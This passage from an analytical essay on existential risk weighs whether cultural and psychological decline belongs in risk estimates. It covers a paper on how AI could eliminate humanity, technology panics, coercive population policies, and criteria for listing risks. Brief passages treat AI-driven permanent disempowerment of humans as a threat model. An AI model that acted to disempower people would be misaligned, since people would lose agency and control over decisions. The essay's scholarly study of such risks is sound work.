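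But they chart only the first two questions. They say a table with all three would be hard to produce because each scenario divides into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because nobody paid for animal disease surveillance, for example, differs from one that starts in a laboratory. The reason is sensible, but the omission leaves most of the human failures off the chart. The scheme also handles culture better as a cause of catastrophe, or as something that weakens the response, than as an outcome. If a contented population has given up governing itself but still has plenty of food and clean water, it is unclear which critical system has failed.

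*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is more useful for describing outcomes. It describes a future along three dimensions: whether humans survive, whether they keep enough civilizational capacity, and whether they have meaningful agency, the practical ability to shape and revise important decisions. The endpoints of these dimensions are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, respectively. The contented population scores well on survival and capacity but badly on agency.

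The paper also shows how a total can leave out slow changes by accident. The probability of reaching any of the endpoints is

P(endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(endpoint without a catastrophe)

where a catastrophe is a civilization-scale disaster and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if one happens. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent, that Q is 80 percent, and that there is a 2 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without any disaster. The total is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.02, or 3 percent. An analyst who studied only disasters would get 1 percent. She would have assumed that the last term was zero, perhaps without noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who leaves it out should state that assumption.

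They cover only AI, give no estimates of their own, and require separate evidence of permanence. Their three dimensions also leave out a society that keeps its agency but uses it cruelly.

### Remedies, and who is already working on them

The sceptic is right that many proposed remedies are impractical, and nobody has shown that a society can steer its culture as Hanson would like, but some smaller remedies have worked in experiments. Ten years after the Rwandan genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' sense of what other people considered normal and made them readier to cooperate and to disagree openly with one another, though it did little to change their personal beliefs. The claim that nothing works is therefore too strong,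 but nobody knows how much a programme like this would reduce the chance of another mass killing.

The objection about existing effort also has some force. Tens of millions of teachers and many thousands of psychologists, journalists and priests already try to improve how people think and behave. Ord noted in 2020 that the body responsible for the treaty against biological weapons, by contrast, had an annual budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. One more researcher there would probably make a bigger difference than one more teacher would in education.

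However, that comparison depends on what the extra person does. Very few of those teachers and psychologists study whether a loss of trust or skill could become irreversible, or how it would affect the response to a plague, so a researcher who took up either question would have few colleagues. The objection is a good reason not to fund more general education to reduce existential risk, but it hardly applies to research on these specific questions.

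### Dramatic threats and dull ones

Paying more attention to culture could mean paying less to viruses and bombs, though some writers think such dramatic threats already get too much. In a 2019 paper in the journal *Foresight*, the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann distinguished "sexy" risks from "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks fit neatly within a scientific discipline, begin suddenly and involve technology. Unsexy risks are messy and gradual, and arise from people's behaviour and attitudes. Kuhlemann argues that people neglect unsexy risks partly because they are harder to picture. Slow changes in culture have all three features of unsexy risks.

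In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the idea of charisma to threats. The sociologist Max Weber used the term for leaders whose followers treat them as superhuman. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, to the Siberian tiger, a charismatic endangered animal. They compare climate change to the blind mole-rat, which is also endangered but which few people love. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one threat means less about another.

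Agar and Vilaça also distinguish intrinsic reasons for worry to change, such as new evidence, from extrinsic ones, such as a gripping film that contains no evidence. This distinction is useful for setting priorities. But to show that people worry too much about AI, they would need to say how much worry it deserves, and they explicitly decline to estimate that.

The evidence for a limited pool of worry is also mixed. When Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, they found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. Other research suggests that attention is limited even when worry is not. Researchers' time and foundations' money are certainly limited, so the sceptic's concern about crowding out still applies to both.

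Neglect also doesn't show that a threat is serious. Kuhlemann's main example of a neglected risk is overpopulation, and Hanson's is a falling population. Each can say that people ignore the danger because it is slow and dull, so a reader can't use that argument to choose between them.

### A long history of panics

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, gives a reason to suspect the opposite bias. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes how each new medium sets off similar fears about the young. In 1941, for instance, an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, worried politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from the beginning because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Before they finish,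 a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to that.

Orben and Andrew Przybylski also analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. This record is a reason for caution about fears that AI is ruining minds, especially since the fears about radio came from qualified people who had collected data.

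The record has limits. Averages can hide people who are more vulnerable. A later study led by Orben found that social media use predicted lower life satisfaction at some ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls. Worries about crime dramas on the radio may have been exaggerated, but radio helped to organise killing in Rwanda. A false alarm about children's well-being is also poor evidence on whether a technology could weaken a government's ability to respond to a plague.

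People may underestimate familiar risks and also overestimate new ones. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." If he is right, people will worry too little about a decline in trust that has lasted fifty years and too much about a chatbot that appeared last spring. Correcting for only one of these biases would make the other worse. It would be better to ask what evidence produced each fear, and whether the same evidence would worry us if it concerned an older technology.

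### Decline as a pretext

A mistaken entry on the list could also do harm. In 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania banned most abortions because it wanted a larger population. Births almost doubled the next year, then fell again as women found illegal abortions. An estimated 10,000 women died from these abortions before the ban ended in 1989. In November 2024, Russia banned material that promotes a child-free life, and supporters of the law pointed to the country's low birth rate. Neither government needed a theory of existential risk to do this, but a respected theory that counted low birth rates as a risk would have made the bans easier to justify.

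Cremer and Kemp's concern about "exceptional actions" to prevent a catastrophe applies beyond culture, since fear of a pandemic can also lead a government to lock people up. But a government can test whether someone carries a virus, and it has no comparable test for whether someone's values have decayed. The people it accuses will often be its critics, and silencing them removes the people best placed to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

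Coercion may not make people safer. Cremer and Kemp cite a study by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, which found that more people die in natural disasters in countries whose constitutions give the government greater emergency powers. This is a correlation, and disaster-prone countries might have chosen such constitutions for other reasons, but it doesn't support a government's claim that it needs more power to save lives.

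Before adopting a remedy, it is reasonable to ask what it would do if the diagnosis were false. If Paluck's radio soap opera had been unnecessary, Rwandans would have lost some time listening to it, whereas Romania's abortion ban, meant to increase the population, would have led to women's deaths whether or not the country needed more people. Remedies that leave people free to argue and to stop also make it easier to discover a mistaken diagnosis.

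### What an entry should state

The sceptic's complaints suggest four conditions for a psychological or cultural change to have its own entry in an analysis:

- **A mechanism:** The entry should say who would behave differently, and how this would help cause a catastrophe, weaken the response or become the outcome.
- **An indicator:** Researchers need something they can observe before the catastrophe. Otherwise they repeat the mistake of inferring Rome's lost vigour from its fall.
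- **A path to irreversibility:** If the change is the outcome, the entry should explain what would keep people from recovering. If it is a cause or a weakened response, the change itself can be temporary, but it must plausibly lead to a catastrophe that is not.
- **A refutation:** The author should name, in advance, a finding that would count against the entry.

The table tries these conditions on three of the proposals.

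| | **Mechanism** | **Indicator** | **Path to irreversibility** | **Finding that would refute it** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distrust in a pandemic** | People ignore quarantines, so a virus spreads further | Trust surveys, checked against how much people actually travel | The virus is deadly enough to kill the last survivors | Distrustful regions follow quarantines as well as similar trusting ones |
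| **Gradual disempowerment** | Governments stop needing people, so they stop serving them | The share of taxes, soldiers and officials that a state could replace with machines | People have nothing left to withhold | States that need their people less remain just as responsive to them |
| **Cultural drift** | Norms change with too little selection to correct them | The gap between how many children people want and how many they have | Each new civilization drifts and falls in turn | Unclear, because Hanson thinks other norms could drift even if fertility recovered |

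The first entry has the best evidence for its mechanism but the least for its path to extinction, since no virus has come close to killing everyone. Governments could start tracking the second entry's indicator now, although no state is near the end of the scale. Hanson could improve the third by naming several norms in advance and saying how many would have to recover before he gave up the theory.

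None of these entries can be given a reliable probability yet. An analyst could still list them separately from the hazards, leaving the probability blank and noting what evidence would be needed to estimate it. She could also say whether a danger seems to be growing or shrinking, as Ord has done for several risks. According to Broad and Metz, he recently judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in no clear direction.
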